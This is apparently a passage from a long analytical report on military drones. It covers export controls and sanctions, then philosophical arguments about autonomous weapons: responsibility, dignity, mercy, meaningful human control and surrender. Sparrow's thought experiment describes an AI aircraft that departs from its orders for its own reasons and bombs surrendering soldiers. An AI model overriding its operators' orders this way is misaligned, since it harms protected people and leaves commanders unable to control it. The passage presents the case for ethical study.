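Myanmar offers the best evidence that a trade control can reduce the use of drones. In September 2024 its military government asked China to stop dual-use goods from reaching the resistance, and China closed some of the border crossings. The price of a farm drone rose from the equivalent of $3,000 in 2023 to about $6,250 by 2025, and the resistance carried out fewer drone strikes. ACLED also attributes the decline to inflation, a weaker currency and better jamming, so the closures explain only part of it. One small group went back to fighting on the ground after losing seven drones to jammers. *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific*, published by the Ukrainian human rights organisation ZMINA, reports a much steeper price rise, from $500 to $6,000, for a drone that resistance groups build themselves. Those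 groups reportedly could not buy batteries.

China's controls worked better against Myanmar's resistance groups than against Ukraine because the groups had fewer alternatives. They have little money and no government to buy on their behalf, and they relied heavily on one border, where the government on the other side chose to enforce the controls. Ukraine has friendly neighbours, foreign aid and hundreds of companies looking for new suppliers.

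### American rules on Chinese drones

A law passed in 2019 bars the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or certain other parts. It is meant to prevent spying and dependence on a rival, not to keep drones from armed groups. The rule has raised costs mainly for the US military, as the prices above suggest. It also gave American companies a reason to find other suppliers. China can still retaliate, and in December 2024 it withheld batteries from an American drone maker.

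Tariffs had a similar effect on other American buyers. In April 2025 the United States added a tariff of 125 per cent on Chinese drones, bringing total duties to about 170 per cent, and prices nearly tripled, according to the Snake Island Institute. Washington suspended most of that increase a month later. These measures would do little to stop a cartel in Mexico or a guerrilla group in Colombia, which can buy the same Chinese drones elsewhere.

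### Sanctions and sellers' checks

Sanctions have changed where Russia gets some of its components. UNITED24 Media compared a 2026 Geran-2 that Ukrainian authorities had taken apart and analysed with one recovered after an attack on Kyiv in February 2025. In the newer drone, Chinese products had replaced some of the simpler Western components, but it still contained recently made parts from the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain and Taiwan.

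Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, sees the falling share of Western parts as proof that sanctions work, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drones increasingly rely on Chinese parts* (2026). His job is to promote sanctions, and Russia might have switched to Chinese parts anyway if they were cheaper or easier to obtain. Even if sanctions caused the switch, Russia replaced the Western parts rather than going without them. These studies don't show what Russia pays for its components or how many drones it would have built without sanctions.

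The Houthis' suppliers have also continued to operate despite an arms embargo. According to The Jerusalem Post, Conflict Armament Research found that some of the electronics from the Red Sea shipments were less than two years old and concluded that the networks buying them were "robust and persistent".

Many exporters ask customers to promise not to put the goods to military use. Conflict Armament Research's *European components used to harden Myanmar weaponised drones* (2025) describes a company on the border between China and Myanmar that signed such a promise for European anti-jamming equipment, then diverted the equipment within weeks of receiving it. The equipment ended up in the Myanmar military's drones. The promise did not prevent the diversion, although the paperwork later helped investigators trace it.

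A manufacturer can also refuse to sell at all. In April 2022 China's largest maker of civilian drones suspended direct sales to Russia and Ukraine. By the middle of the year, the price of one popular model in Ukraine had risen 12 per cent, from about $2,600 to $2,900. The volunteers paying for the drones had to spend slightly more, but the army continued to get them through resellers.

Registering drones and their owners might make resale easier to trace. Colombia's government proposed this in July 2025, along with import rules and an offence for arming a drone with explosives, but the bill was still before the Senate in October. While it was pending, anyone in Colombia could fly a drone of up to 25 kilograms without authorisation in most circumstances. Armed groups would presumably not register their drones, so the main benefit would come from making dealers keep records. The authorities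 would also have to distinguish suspicious purchases from legitimate ones in a market where registered drones rose from 55 in 2022 to 7,291 in 2025.

### Rules on explosives

Explosives are easier to regulate than motors or cameras because they have far fewer legitimate buyers. But licensing rules can do little in places the government doesn't control, and the groups that use armed drones most are already fighting wars and have other weapons. UNMAS says Colombian groups draw on expertise from more than fifty years of conflict and have recruited former fighters who know how to handle explosives. In Myanmar, newer resistance groups make their own munitions or get help from older ethnic armies, some of which run weapons factories.

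These rules probably matter more in peaceful countries, where a would-be attacker would have to obtain an explosive without attracting police attention. The evidence is indirect. Drones are on sale almost everywhere, but the attacks that ACLED records are concentrated in countries with wars or powerful criminal groups. Differences in motive could explain that pattern as well as differences in access to explosives. Expertise also seems to be scarce. Mexican cartels had plenty of money and could buy drones online, but they still sought out former Colombian soldiers to help arm them.

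## Objections in principle to machines that choose whom to kill

Some philosophers, lawyers and religious leaders would object to letting a drone choose whom to kill even if it could always tell soldiers from civilians and never hit the wrong person. Heyns (2017), a human rights lawyer who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, separates the question of whether such weapons can pick lawful targets as well as people can from the question of whether they should, even if they can.

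People who object in principle to machines that choose whom to kill usually argue that nobody could be held responsible for the deaths, that being killed by a machine violates a person's dignity, or that killing requires a kind of judgment machines don't have. They need an argument like these because disgust is not enough. Leveringhaus (2022) warns in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* that the "Yuck factor" is an unreliable guide to ethics, since people can find harmless things repulsive and feel nothing about real wrongs.

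### Who answers for the death

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and shown that they want to surrender. These soldiers are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), so they are protected from attack. The machine has not malfunctioned. It understood the situation and had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow finds no one whom a court could fairly try for this attack. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap.

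1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers of an autonomous weapon can't fairly answer for choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. A commander can't fairly answer for them either, once the weapon really chooses its own targets.
4. The machine can't answer for anything, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
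6. So armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow's opening premise covers lawful killings as well as crimes, so his objection doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes. He thinks the least we owe an enemy is that somebody takes responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that the enemy's family is entitled to know who made it and why. In his view, killing someone without anybody taking responsibility treats him "like vermin". Sparrow accepts that wars produce accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame, including anti-personnel mines.

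Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers makes the gap in responsibility more plausible. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real choices, so the officer who sent him doesn't fully control what he does, but the child understands too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects intelligent weapons to be in the same position. He thinks punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that other people could pity, and he doubts that any machine ever will. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this. But as Sparrow observes, a machine that could truly suffer would deserve the same concern as a soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose of using a machine.

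The obvious reply is that the commander who switched the weapon on is responsible. Leveringhaus points out that this commander knows an autonomous weapon may do something unforeseen and chooses to expose other people to that risk. If the choice was reckless, he is to blame for the result even though he couldn't have said in advance who would die. The example of child soldiers supports this reply at least as well as it supports Sparrow's argument, since most people blame the adult who armed the child. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter for an American defence studies centre, gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship has a negligent collision. The navy still relieves her of command, because responsibility comes with the post.

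Sparrow considered this answer and thought it unfair. A commander might test the weapon, give lawful orders and have no warning, yet still be punished for a massacre he neither ordered nor controlled. This is a good reason not to convict him of murder, but a weaker reason to clear him of all responsibility, because he did decide to deploy the weapon. Punishing him would be less unfair if he had agreed beforehand to answer for whatever the weapon does, though that agreement wouldn't make him guilty.

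If the weapon works perfectly, the commander's position is simpler. Suppose he orders it to attack the soldiers on a ridge, and it kills only soldiers there. He can tell their families who made the decision and why. He can't explain why one soldier died rather than the one beside him, but a gunner who shelled the ridge couldn't either. The responsibility gap arises when a weapon departs from its orders for reasons of its own, as Sparrow's aircraft does. A drone that searches a field for shapes it has learned to recognise is very different. Sparrow described an American munition meant to search 33 square miles for its own targets, but still concluded that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. His objection therefore applies to far fewer weapons than the Pentagon's definition of autonomy covers.

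In *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, Robillard (2025) denies that there could be a responsibility gap. If the weapon is a real decision-maker, it is responsible for its own choices and has rights, or at least interests that matter morally. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who designed, ordered and used it. He is probably right about today's weapons, but he overlooks children, who make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. If a machine could be like that, there could be a gap. Robillard believes that no program will ever be conscious or a genuine agent, but that is a separate claim that doesn't follow from his two options.

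Leveringhaus also questions whether a killing is wrong just because nobody can be held responsible for it. In one tradition of moral philosophy, whether a killing is permissible depends on the killer's intentions. In another, it depends on whether the target has made himself liable to attack. On the second view, a soldier who is wrongly shelling a village has made himself liable by what he is doing, so any person or machine may stop him. People would still want to know who sent the machine, but failing to find out wouldn't make the killing wrong.

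Filler thinks any gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". An army can decide before it deploys a weapon who will answer for it, and it can refuse to field a system whose behaviour it can't predict. Good records help, but a log only shows how the machine reached its output, and a person still has to answer for the consequences. Filler worries most about officers who hide behind the machine and treat its recommendation as permission, which he calls a "moral car wash". Pope Leo XIV also puts the responsibility on people, but on developers. On 30 October 2026 he said that they must clearly bear responsibility for what their AI agents do, according to AFPBB News' *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026). He was speaking about AI in general, and Sparrow would think it unfair to hold the developers of a truly autonomous weapon responsible.

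If Filler is right, the objection becomes a requirement that a particular person accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon before any army uses it. Armies could easily fail to meet that requirement. Heyns warns that when responsibility is spread over many people, in effect nobody has it. A state can always pay compensation, as the United States did after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales murdered Afghan civilians in 2012 without orders, but a family can be compensated without learning who decided that their son should die.

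### Dignity and death by algorithm

Even if an officer is ready to take full responsibility, an autonomous weapon chooses to kill a soldier without understanding what killing is. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn argue that programming a robot to kill people treats "a rational being as if it were merely an object". Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, quotes the passage in a 2018 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

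The philosopher Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from the law. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, explains his view that the laws of war, unlike the rules of chess, always need interpreting, and so presuppose a human being who interprets them. Heyns builds on this. People have no right to kill without applying their minds, so they have no such right to hand over to a machine. He concludes that a killing without human deliberation is arbitrary, and violates both the right to life and the right to dignity. Put together, these arguments come to something like this:

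1. Every person has dignity, including a soldier whom the enemy may lawfully kill.
2. To respect that dignity, whoever decides to kill him must be able to grasp what a human life is and what it means to end one.
3. A machine can't grasp this.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, the machine makes the decision.
5. So killing someone with an autonomous weapon violates his dignity, however accurate the weapon is.

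Heyns finds his best support outside war. Human rights lawyers widely reject laws that impose the death penalty on everyone who meets certain criteria, because the legislature decides that people will die without considering their individual cases. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because this would violate the passengers' dignity. Heyns sees the same fault in autonomous weapons, because somebody decides in the abstract that people of a certain kind may die and nobody considers the actual person before the weapon fires. He adds that almost nobody would let a computer pass a death sentence, even if lawyers couldn't tell its rulings from a judge's.

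The comparison with courts has a weakness, however. A judge has to ask what the accused has done, but the law of war, as Heyns accepts, lets a soldier shoot an enemy soldier just for belonging to the other army. Killing people as members of a category is therefore normal in war, with or without machines.

Leveringhaus compares autonomous weapons with weapons that armies already use. A mortar crew fires at a position and may never learn whom it killed. During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO pilots bombed set coordinates from 15,000 feet without seeing their targets, and they probably weren't thinking about the value of each life below. With an autonomous weapon, a person decides to attack enemy soldiers, and the machine only selects which of them to hit. Leveringhaus thinks this is no worse for the victim's dignity than letting the choice of victim depend on where a shell lands. Pop makes a similar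 argument. Kant based human dignity on our ability to govern ourselves by moral principles, and Pop argues that every weapon that kills a person destroys that ability.

Some of these comparisons are better than others. A cruise missile usually flies to a building that a person has picked, so it is a weak precedent for machines that pick their own targets. Artillery is closer, since a gunner doesn't choose individuals, but somebody still decides where and when to fire. The mine is the closest precedent, because nobody decides when it will go off or whom it will kill, and it may lie in place for months first.

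Most states have agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, so defenders of autonomous weapons can't rely much on mines as a precedent. But states banned these mines mainly because they maim civilians, and the ban doesn't cover anti-tank mines, which kill a crew with just as little understanding. If the lack of understanding were the main thing wrong with a weapon, anti-tank mines should have caused similar outrage. A critic of autonomous weapons could consistently condemn all mines, but could then no longer claim to be defending a rule that armies already follow.

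In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow conceded that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves was weaker than critics had sometimes claimed, though he thought it strong enough to support a ban. In a reply with the same title, Jenkins and Purves (2016) argued that any difference in respect between these weapons and accepted ones is an illusion.

Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that autonomous weapons differ from shells in how they select people. Software has to classify a person as a target before it attacks him, which turns him into a statistical object in a way that a shell does not. It isn't obvious that this makes the software worse, since a soldier under shellfire gets no consideration at all, while a drone might at least detect a white flag. Renic and Schwarz also argue that killing by machine dehumanises the people who do it, because routine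 and official approval wear down their restraint. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about how people will behave, which evidence could confirm or refute.

In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker argues that the dignity objection is an awkward basis for rules that hostile armies are supposed to obey. Armies will probably prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous and remote control, like Anduril's Altius, so outsiders often won't be able to tell whether a death violated the victim's dignity. Baker admits that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, as with a peeping Tom who never gets caught.

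Sharkey finds the word "dignity" difficult because it can mean a worth that nobody can lose, a social rank, or the bearing of someone like Nelson Mandela under hardship. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher restricts it to a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation. He thinks autonomous weapons threaten the dignity of civilians mainly by making them live in dread, which remotely piloted drones can also do. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons are against human dignity, but she thinks the same of other weapons that cause great suffering. She therefore would not rest the case against autonomous weapons on dignity alone. She finds it more convincing to argue that machines can't reliably tell civilians from fighters.

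*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons: Put Human Dignity First* (Rosert and Sauer, 2019) gives the opposite advice in its title. Sharkey's preferred argument would lose its force if machines became good enough at telling people apart, though she sees no good reason to expect that. The dignity argument doesn't depend on how well the machines work, but people disagree about what "dignity" means.

**Consciousness.** Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, asks what bothers people about death by machine. He imagines a weapon that reasons at length about the value of human life, never kills out of fear or revenge, and would sooner let itself be destroyed than kill unnecessarily. If being killed by this weapon still seems undignified, the reason can't be that it doesn't think or that it ignores the value of life. Haiden concludes that the reason is its lack of consciousness. The machine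 experiences nothing, so it can't feel the weight of its decision or see its target as somebody with a point of view.

He then looks for a reason why this would violate the target's dignity and finds no conclusive one. Using such weapons might lead people to see their enemies as vermin, but it doesn't have to. The target can't plead with a machine, but engineers could build one that accepts surrender, perhaps more dependably than an angry soldier would. The people who launch the weapon still make a moral decision when they choose to launch it.

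Haiden takes most seriously the idea that sending a machine without consciousness to kill someone expresses disrespect. He compares this to a newspaper sending a critic with no feeling for music to review a pianist. The pianist has some reason to feel slighted, but might also be glad of a fair and well-informed review, so what the act expresses depends partly on how people choose to see it. Haiden thinks people need to settle how to show respect for conscious life before the dignity argument can go further.

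His account explains the intuition better than talk of "unthinking" machines does, but it oddly implies that a conscious machine that enjoyed killing would pass the test, while the careful unconscious one would fail it. Heyns admits that some people have no sense of the value of life too, and an officer who feels nothing when he orders a strike shows his victims no more understanding than a machine would. A defender of the dignity argument could reasonably answer that the officer was able to understand and that we can blame him for not trying. But that answer relies on his being responsible for what he did, so the dignity argument then depends on the argument about responsibility.

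### Mercy and practical judgment

Armed men may have gathered in a field to bury their dead. The law might permit an attack on them, and a decent officer might still decide to wait. Philosophers call this ability to see what matters in a particular case practical wisdom. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser based an objection on it, which Robillard (2018), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, summarises before rejecting it. In outline:

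1. Deciding well whether to kill takes moral judgment, which nobody can reduce to a set of rules.
2. A machine that only follows rules therefore lacks this judgment.
3. Even a machine that always reached the right decision would not be acting for the right reasons.
4. Decisions to kill belong with somebody who has moral judgment and can act for the right reasons.
5. So people should not leave these decisions to machines.

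The claim about rules is weaker than it once was, because software that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write the rules down. It might learn from thousands of cases what no programmer could have put into words, but that still leaves the claim about reasons.

A soldier who spares a prisoner only because he hopes for a reward has a poor motive, but he has done the right thing and the prisoner has no complaint. If acting for a bad reason doesn't make it wrong to spare someone, then a machine's acting for no reason may not make a lawful killing wrong. Robillard holds that a weapon isn't an agent and that its behaviour is the collective action of the people who built and used it. On that view, we should judge their reasons.

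The objection is stronger when it is based on mercy. Heyns writes that a killing in war must normally be lawful, and a human being must also think it necessary in that particular case. An autonomous weapon removes the second requirement. His example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross. Instead he escorted it to safety so that other German aircraft would not attack it.

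Leveringhaus bases his own argument on the ability to refuse. Soldiers have often failed to fire at the enemy even when ordered to, whereas an autonomous weapon will carry out its program once it has selected a target, leaving no chance for somebody to change his mind. He doesn't say that this wrongs the target, because enemy soldiers have no right to mercy. His argument is more modest than the dignity argument and easier to defend, but it is also easier to outweigh, because if nobody is owed mercy, saving enough lives could justify giving it up. Leveringhaus accepts this, and says only that the people who want such weapons must show that the gain is large.

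Engineers could also program a drone to spare soldiers who are asleep, running away or carrying a wounded comrade, even where the law may allow it to attack them. Those soldiers would survive, as the bomber's crew did. But the programmer would have chosen to spare them in advance, and only in situations he had thought of, while Stigler was responding to what he saw. Filler notes that machines don't seek revenge but can't recognise mercy either. The discretion that let Stigler spare a crew has also let other soldiers murder prisoners, so removing it would prevent some killings and cause others, and which effect would be larger is a question about consequences.

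Letting machines make these decisions might also erode people's moral judgment. Filler cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues that such judgment is a skill that weakens without practice. An officer who has approved a machine's choices for years may be poorly prepared to overrule one when he ought to.

### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

Most critics don't want to remove computers from weapons altogether, so they need a way to distinguish machines that help people decide from machines that decide for them. Article 36, a British campaign group, proposed that people should have meaningful human control over each individual attack. Heyns takes this to mean that the weapon must remain a tool in human hands. He doesn't require complete control, and can even imagine it being enough for people to program a weapon and then be able to override it, if the override is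 real and the attack is slow enough for someone to use it.

This is surprisingly permissive for someone who compares autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty, since programming a weapon also means deciding in advance. On his account, nearly everything depends on the override. *The Ethical and Legal Case Against Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) observes that some of the objections in principle support particularly strict human control. Someone has to consider each person if the problem is that nobody considers the person about to die, but much less control is enough if the problem is only that nobody takes the blame.

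On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV called for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of every decision about people's lives, their freedom or the use of force. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, reports that his main concern was to preserve human responsibility, and that he urged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. "Oversight" is a looser word than "control", and taken alone it might allow a weapon to choose its own targets while an officer watched. But the oversight would hardly be "informed" if the officer couldn't see what the weapon was about to attack, or "effective" if he couldn't stop it in time.

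"Meaningful human command" shifts attention from the moment of attack to the orders that come before it. The commander uses his judgment when he sets the purpose, area, time limit and kinds of target, and the weapon carries out his decision. Filler defends this approach, arguing that a commander whose weapon stays within such limits has delegated carrying out the attack but not the responsibility for it. Armies already treat human subordinates this way. But a sergeant with orders to attack a trench can see that the soldiers in it are surrendering, or decide that the attack has become pointless, and hold his fire. A weapon can do this only if somebody foresaw the situation or can still reach the weapon by radio.

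| Worry | Human control over each attack | Human command through prior orders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers for the death | Met | Met, if a named person accepts responsibility and the weapon keeps to its orders |
| A machine decides that this person should die | Met, if somebody considers the particular target | Met only if it is enough to consider the group |
| Nobody can show mercy | Met for as long as somebody can call off the attack | Not met after launch, unless somebody can recall the weapon |

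An army that adopts the standard of command can therefore deal with Sparrow's objection while leaving most of Heyns's and Leveringhaus's in place.

### A soldier picked ten seconds earlier

A drone pilot sees a soldier with a rifle crossing a field and marks him on the screen. The software takes over the steering, and the drone hits him ten seconds later, after flying about 170 metres at 60 kilometres an hour. Under the American definition this is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target.

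There is no responsibility gap here, because the pilot chose the soldier and a commander authorised the attack. Sparrow says that fire-and-forget weapons, which pursue a target without further guidance, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. If the software swerves and hits somebody else, the people who used it accepted that risk, just as gunners accept that a shell may fall short.

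The dignity objection is also weak here. A person looked at this soldier and decided that he should die, and a mortar crew gives less attention than that to the individuals it kills. Heyns discusses a similar case, in which a weapon enters a building and kills an enemy commander but spares the civilians inside. He thinks this could count as meaningful human control, because a person identified the target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after launch.

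The pilot's ability to show mercy is harder to preserve. Suppose that after four seconds the soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands. He is now *hors de combat*, and attacking him would be a crime. The pilot can steer the drone away only if the link still works. A mortar crew can't call back a bomb either, even though the bomb can spend twenty seconds or more in the air. But the bomb lands where the crew aimed it, while the drone follows the man as he walks forward to surrender. The pilot is most likely to lose the power to spare him when jamming is heavy, which is also when the software is most useful.

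Small changes to the case make a large difference. If the flight takes ten minutes instead of ten seconds, the soldier may have surrendered or joined a stretcher party, and the pilot's decision is out of date. If the drone loses him behind a barn and targets another person in uniform, no human chose that person, and the drone has become an autonomous weapon, however its maker describes it.

Human approval can also be too cursory to count as a real choice. In 2007 Sparrow described fighter pilots who would rely on a computer to label other aircraft as friends or foes, and asked whether they could really be responsible for attacks based on those labels. Drone fleets make the problem worse. If three operators have to approve targets for 36 drones within a minute, each has five seconds per target. That may be long enough to press a button, but not to notice that a man with a rifle is helping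 a wounded friend. Each attack would still count as semi-autonomous, even though the software had in practice chosen the target.

A semi-autonomous drone therefore avoids these objections only if a person has time to consider the target, the target can't be confused with somebody else, and little can change before impact. More autonomy could help with the last condition. Software on the drone could break off the attack when the target raises his hands, even if the drone has lost contact with its operator. The machine would then be making a life-and-death decision alone, but none of the objections applies to a decision to spare someone, because they concern who may decide to kill.

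## Moral arguments that turn on consequences

In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that an army fighting a just war has a duty to use remotely piloted drones because they keep its soldiers safer. Under his "principle of unnecessary risk", anyone who orders a soldier to do something worthwhile should choose the least dangerous way of doing it, unless a more dangerous way achieves something that a safer one can't. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his view that drones continue "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe". Strawser later helped to develop an objection to killer robots, which is that machines lack the moral judgment to kill.

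Erich Riesen explains the resulting rule in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the Blog of the APA. A military acting justly must replace crewed aircraft with drones if it can do so "without a significant loss of capability". By the same reasoning, an army that could wreck the radar station equally well with drones would be wrong to send twelve people. The rule wouldn't forbid the Caracas raid, which drones alone could not have carried out. It also doesn't justify an aggressor's use of drones, since it applies only to just actions. But an unjust side can also acquire weapons developed for just wars, and both armies in Ukraine now fly much the same kinds of drones.

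The choice of weapon also affects the danger to civilians. Suppose the raid on the radar station would kill one soldier and no civilians on average, while a drone attack would kill no soldiers but two farm workers nearby. Strawser's principle doesn't require the drones here, because it excludes methods that are unjust or make the world worse. But an army anxious to protect its own people might overlook that condition. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, argue that the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and that some will. But Hall cites a critic of piloted drones, Jai Galliott, who argues that drone warfare violates proportionality, the requirement that harm not be excessive compared with the good achieved.

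Strawser did not extend his principle to weapons that choose their own targets, because he thought the objections to such weapons in themselves were strong enough to override it. Riesen thinks he should have. A drone pilot in Nevada is already in almost no physical danger, so Riesen adds psychological harm and guilt to the risks from which a state should protect its soldiers. He concludes that a state should use autonomous weapons if they obey the laws of war as well as the average piloted system does.

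Riesen may underestimate the physical danger to drone operators, since Russia hunts Ukrainian drone crews close to the front. Software that let one person do a whole crew's work would keep the rest of the crew out of range.

### Robots without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that robots could obey the laws of war better than people do. A frightened soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may shoot because waiting could get him killed. A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so its makers can program it to wait for more certainty before firing. It also won't shoot to avenge a dead friend. Riesen adds that armies could demand more certainty about each target from robots than from soldiers, and could use non-lethal force where soldiers would have to kill to stay safe. He cites John Canning's hope for a machine that would target people's weapons instead of the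 people holding them.

Most of these advantages don't require autonomy. A remote pilot isn't in danger from the figure in the doorway either, and Riesen accepts that his argument about non-lethal force applies equally to piloted drones. Autonomy would remove the pilot's anger and tiredness, but these don't explain every wrongful attack. Ramos's platoon in Afghanistan fired on the wrong place because several honest reports seemed to agree, and software given the same reports might have identified the same place with as much confidence.

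Today's small attack drones are also badly suited to restraint. An FPV drone can wait only as long as its battery lasts, and its warhead can't destroy a rifle without endangering the person holding it.

### Telling fighters from civilians

Critics reply that software can't reliably tell who is a lawful target. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that they misunderstand the principle of distinction, which requires armies to direct their attacks only at fighters and military objects. The principle mainly governs how armies use weapons, so the same weapon can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. An autonomous anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks is very dangerous near a building site, but much less dangerous where there are no civilians.

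The share of a drone's targets who are civilians depends on where it is used. Suppose software correctly classifies 99 per cent of both fighters and civilians. On a stretch of front with 990 soldiers and 10 civilians, it would identify about 980 soldiers and, on average, 0.1 civilians as fighters. In a town with 10 fighters and 990 civilians, it would identify about ten of each as fighters, so half its targets would be civilians. A buyer therefore cannot judge the risk to civilians from a manufacturer's accuracy figure without knowing who else will be in the area.

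Uniforms make it easier to tell fighters from civilians, and *Bombs, Bots* reports that machines can already recognise them. Where fighters wear no uniforms, even human soldiers must often hold their fire until somebody takes part in the fighting. A machine could do the same by looking for people who are aiming weapons. The article concedes that lookouts, couriers and people directing mortar fire by telephone are harder to spot, and that a cautious program would treat them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. That would protect civilians, but it might let through special forces in civilian clothes, such as the Polish team in Bavaria. An army that kept losing radar stations to such teams would be tempted to make its software less cautious.

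The most difficult example in *Bombs, Bots* is an enemy headquarters in a city, where five to ten civilians work. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small autonomous drone with a gun would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The article argues that if the bomb is lawful then so is the drone, and that an army with both would have to use the drone because it does less harm. A critic could object that the drone singles out the cleaner, whereas the bomb kills her only because she is nearby. The article answers that a drone isn't an agent and so can't attack anyone. The commander is the attacker, and his target is the headquarters whichever weapon he uses.

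This is a good argument for preferring the drone to the bomb, but the duty to minimise harm applies to every weapon the commander could use. If a pilot could fly a similar drone through the building, he would probably recognise a mop, and the commander would then have to choose the piloted drone. The autonomous drone would be the better choice only if the radio link failed indoors, the army had too few pilots, or the pilots reacted too slowly.

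A wound is harder to recognise than a uniform. The law protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, which depends on what the attacker can reasonably know. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming, but the pilot of a fast jet can't. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* applies the same standard to autonomous weapons, so their users have to take more care as the sensors improve and the weapon gets closer. An army can't escape this duty by buying drones with poor cameras, because the duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon. A small drone hovering three metres above a man gives its users a view more like the infantryman's than the jet pilot's, so they should have to meet a high standard.

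*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a drone detects wounded soldiers and an AI assistant indicates to the operator that there is no valid target. Armies would need to know how often such software fails at night, in smoke, or when a wounded man lies face down.

### Surrendering to a machine

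A soldier who wants to surrender must show it clearly, for example by putting down his weapon and raising his hands. *Bombs, Bots* concludes that software needs to recognise only his gestures, not his intentions, and reports that some existing autonomous systems can already do this.

Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones flown by human pilots. Under a Ukrainian scheme called "I Want to Live", a Russian soldier can contact a hotline and go to an agreed place. When a drone arrives, he raises his hands, the pilot moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, and he follows it to Ukrainian troops. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) reports that the scheme received 1.2 million inquiries in its first months, although the defence ministry had published video of only one successful surrender.

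Reports of soldiers surrendering to ground robots came later. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade published footage from Kharkiv region, where it said drones and robots had destroyed Russian bunkers. According to the Kyiv Independent (2025), the surviving soldiers surrendered when another robot approached, and drones guided them out. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think-tank, describes the surrender of three Russians to a robot near Lyman in January 2026 as probably the first of its kind, so it either missed the earlier case or did not accept the brigade's account.

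Both armies publicise such surrenders. In June 2026 the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported that a Russian drone had helped a Ukrainian soldier reach Russian lines and surrender. In July a Ukrainian regiment said that three Russians near Pokrovsk had surrendered by following its loudspeaker drone, according to 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news outlet. Neither army is likely to publish footage of its drone killing someone trying to surrender, so these cases don't show how often surrender succeeds.

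The biggest claim comes from Operation Vivaldi, in which Ukraine says it captured more than 250 Russians with the help of remotely controlled robots. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) note in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* that CNN could not verify this. In the video, human soldiers guard the prisoners, some of whom describe eating bark and grass after their supplies ran out. Hunger may have contributed as much to their surrender as the robots did.

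The law on surrendering to aircraft is still disputed. During the Iraq war, American helicopter pilots killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that people on the ground can't surrender to an aircraft. William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, two American military law professors, reject that advice in Articles of War. They compare a Ukrainian drone pilot to a lone infantryman sent to collect prisoners, because the pilot can see people raise their hands, acknowledge them and lead them away. An autonomous drone would need software that could do all of this, and enough battery to finish the journey.

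Fake surrenders would be another problem. Arkin's robot can treat a man with his hands up as surrendering because only the robot is at risk. But if soldiers learned that raising their hands made drones fly away, some would do it and then return to their trench. Legally, they would not have surrendered, because surrender requires submitting to the captor. The drone would have to keep watching them until somebody arrived, and an army without enough drones or people for that might switch the feature off.

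### Whether safer wars are easier to start

Governments may hesitate to start a war if they expect many of their own soldiers to die. Amoroso and Tamburrini, whom Riesen quotes, expect autonomous weapons to weaken that restraint and lead to more military operations without democratic scrutiny. Rosert and Sauer argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that modern wars already put little political or financial strain on democratic societies. They fear that a society whose soldiers no longer bear the burden of killing would also lose touch with humanitarian norms.

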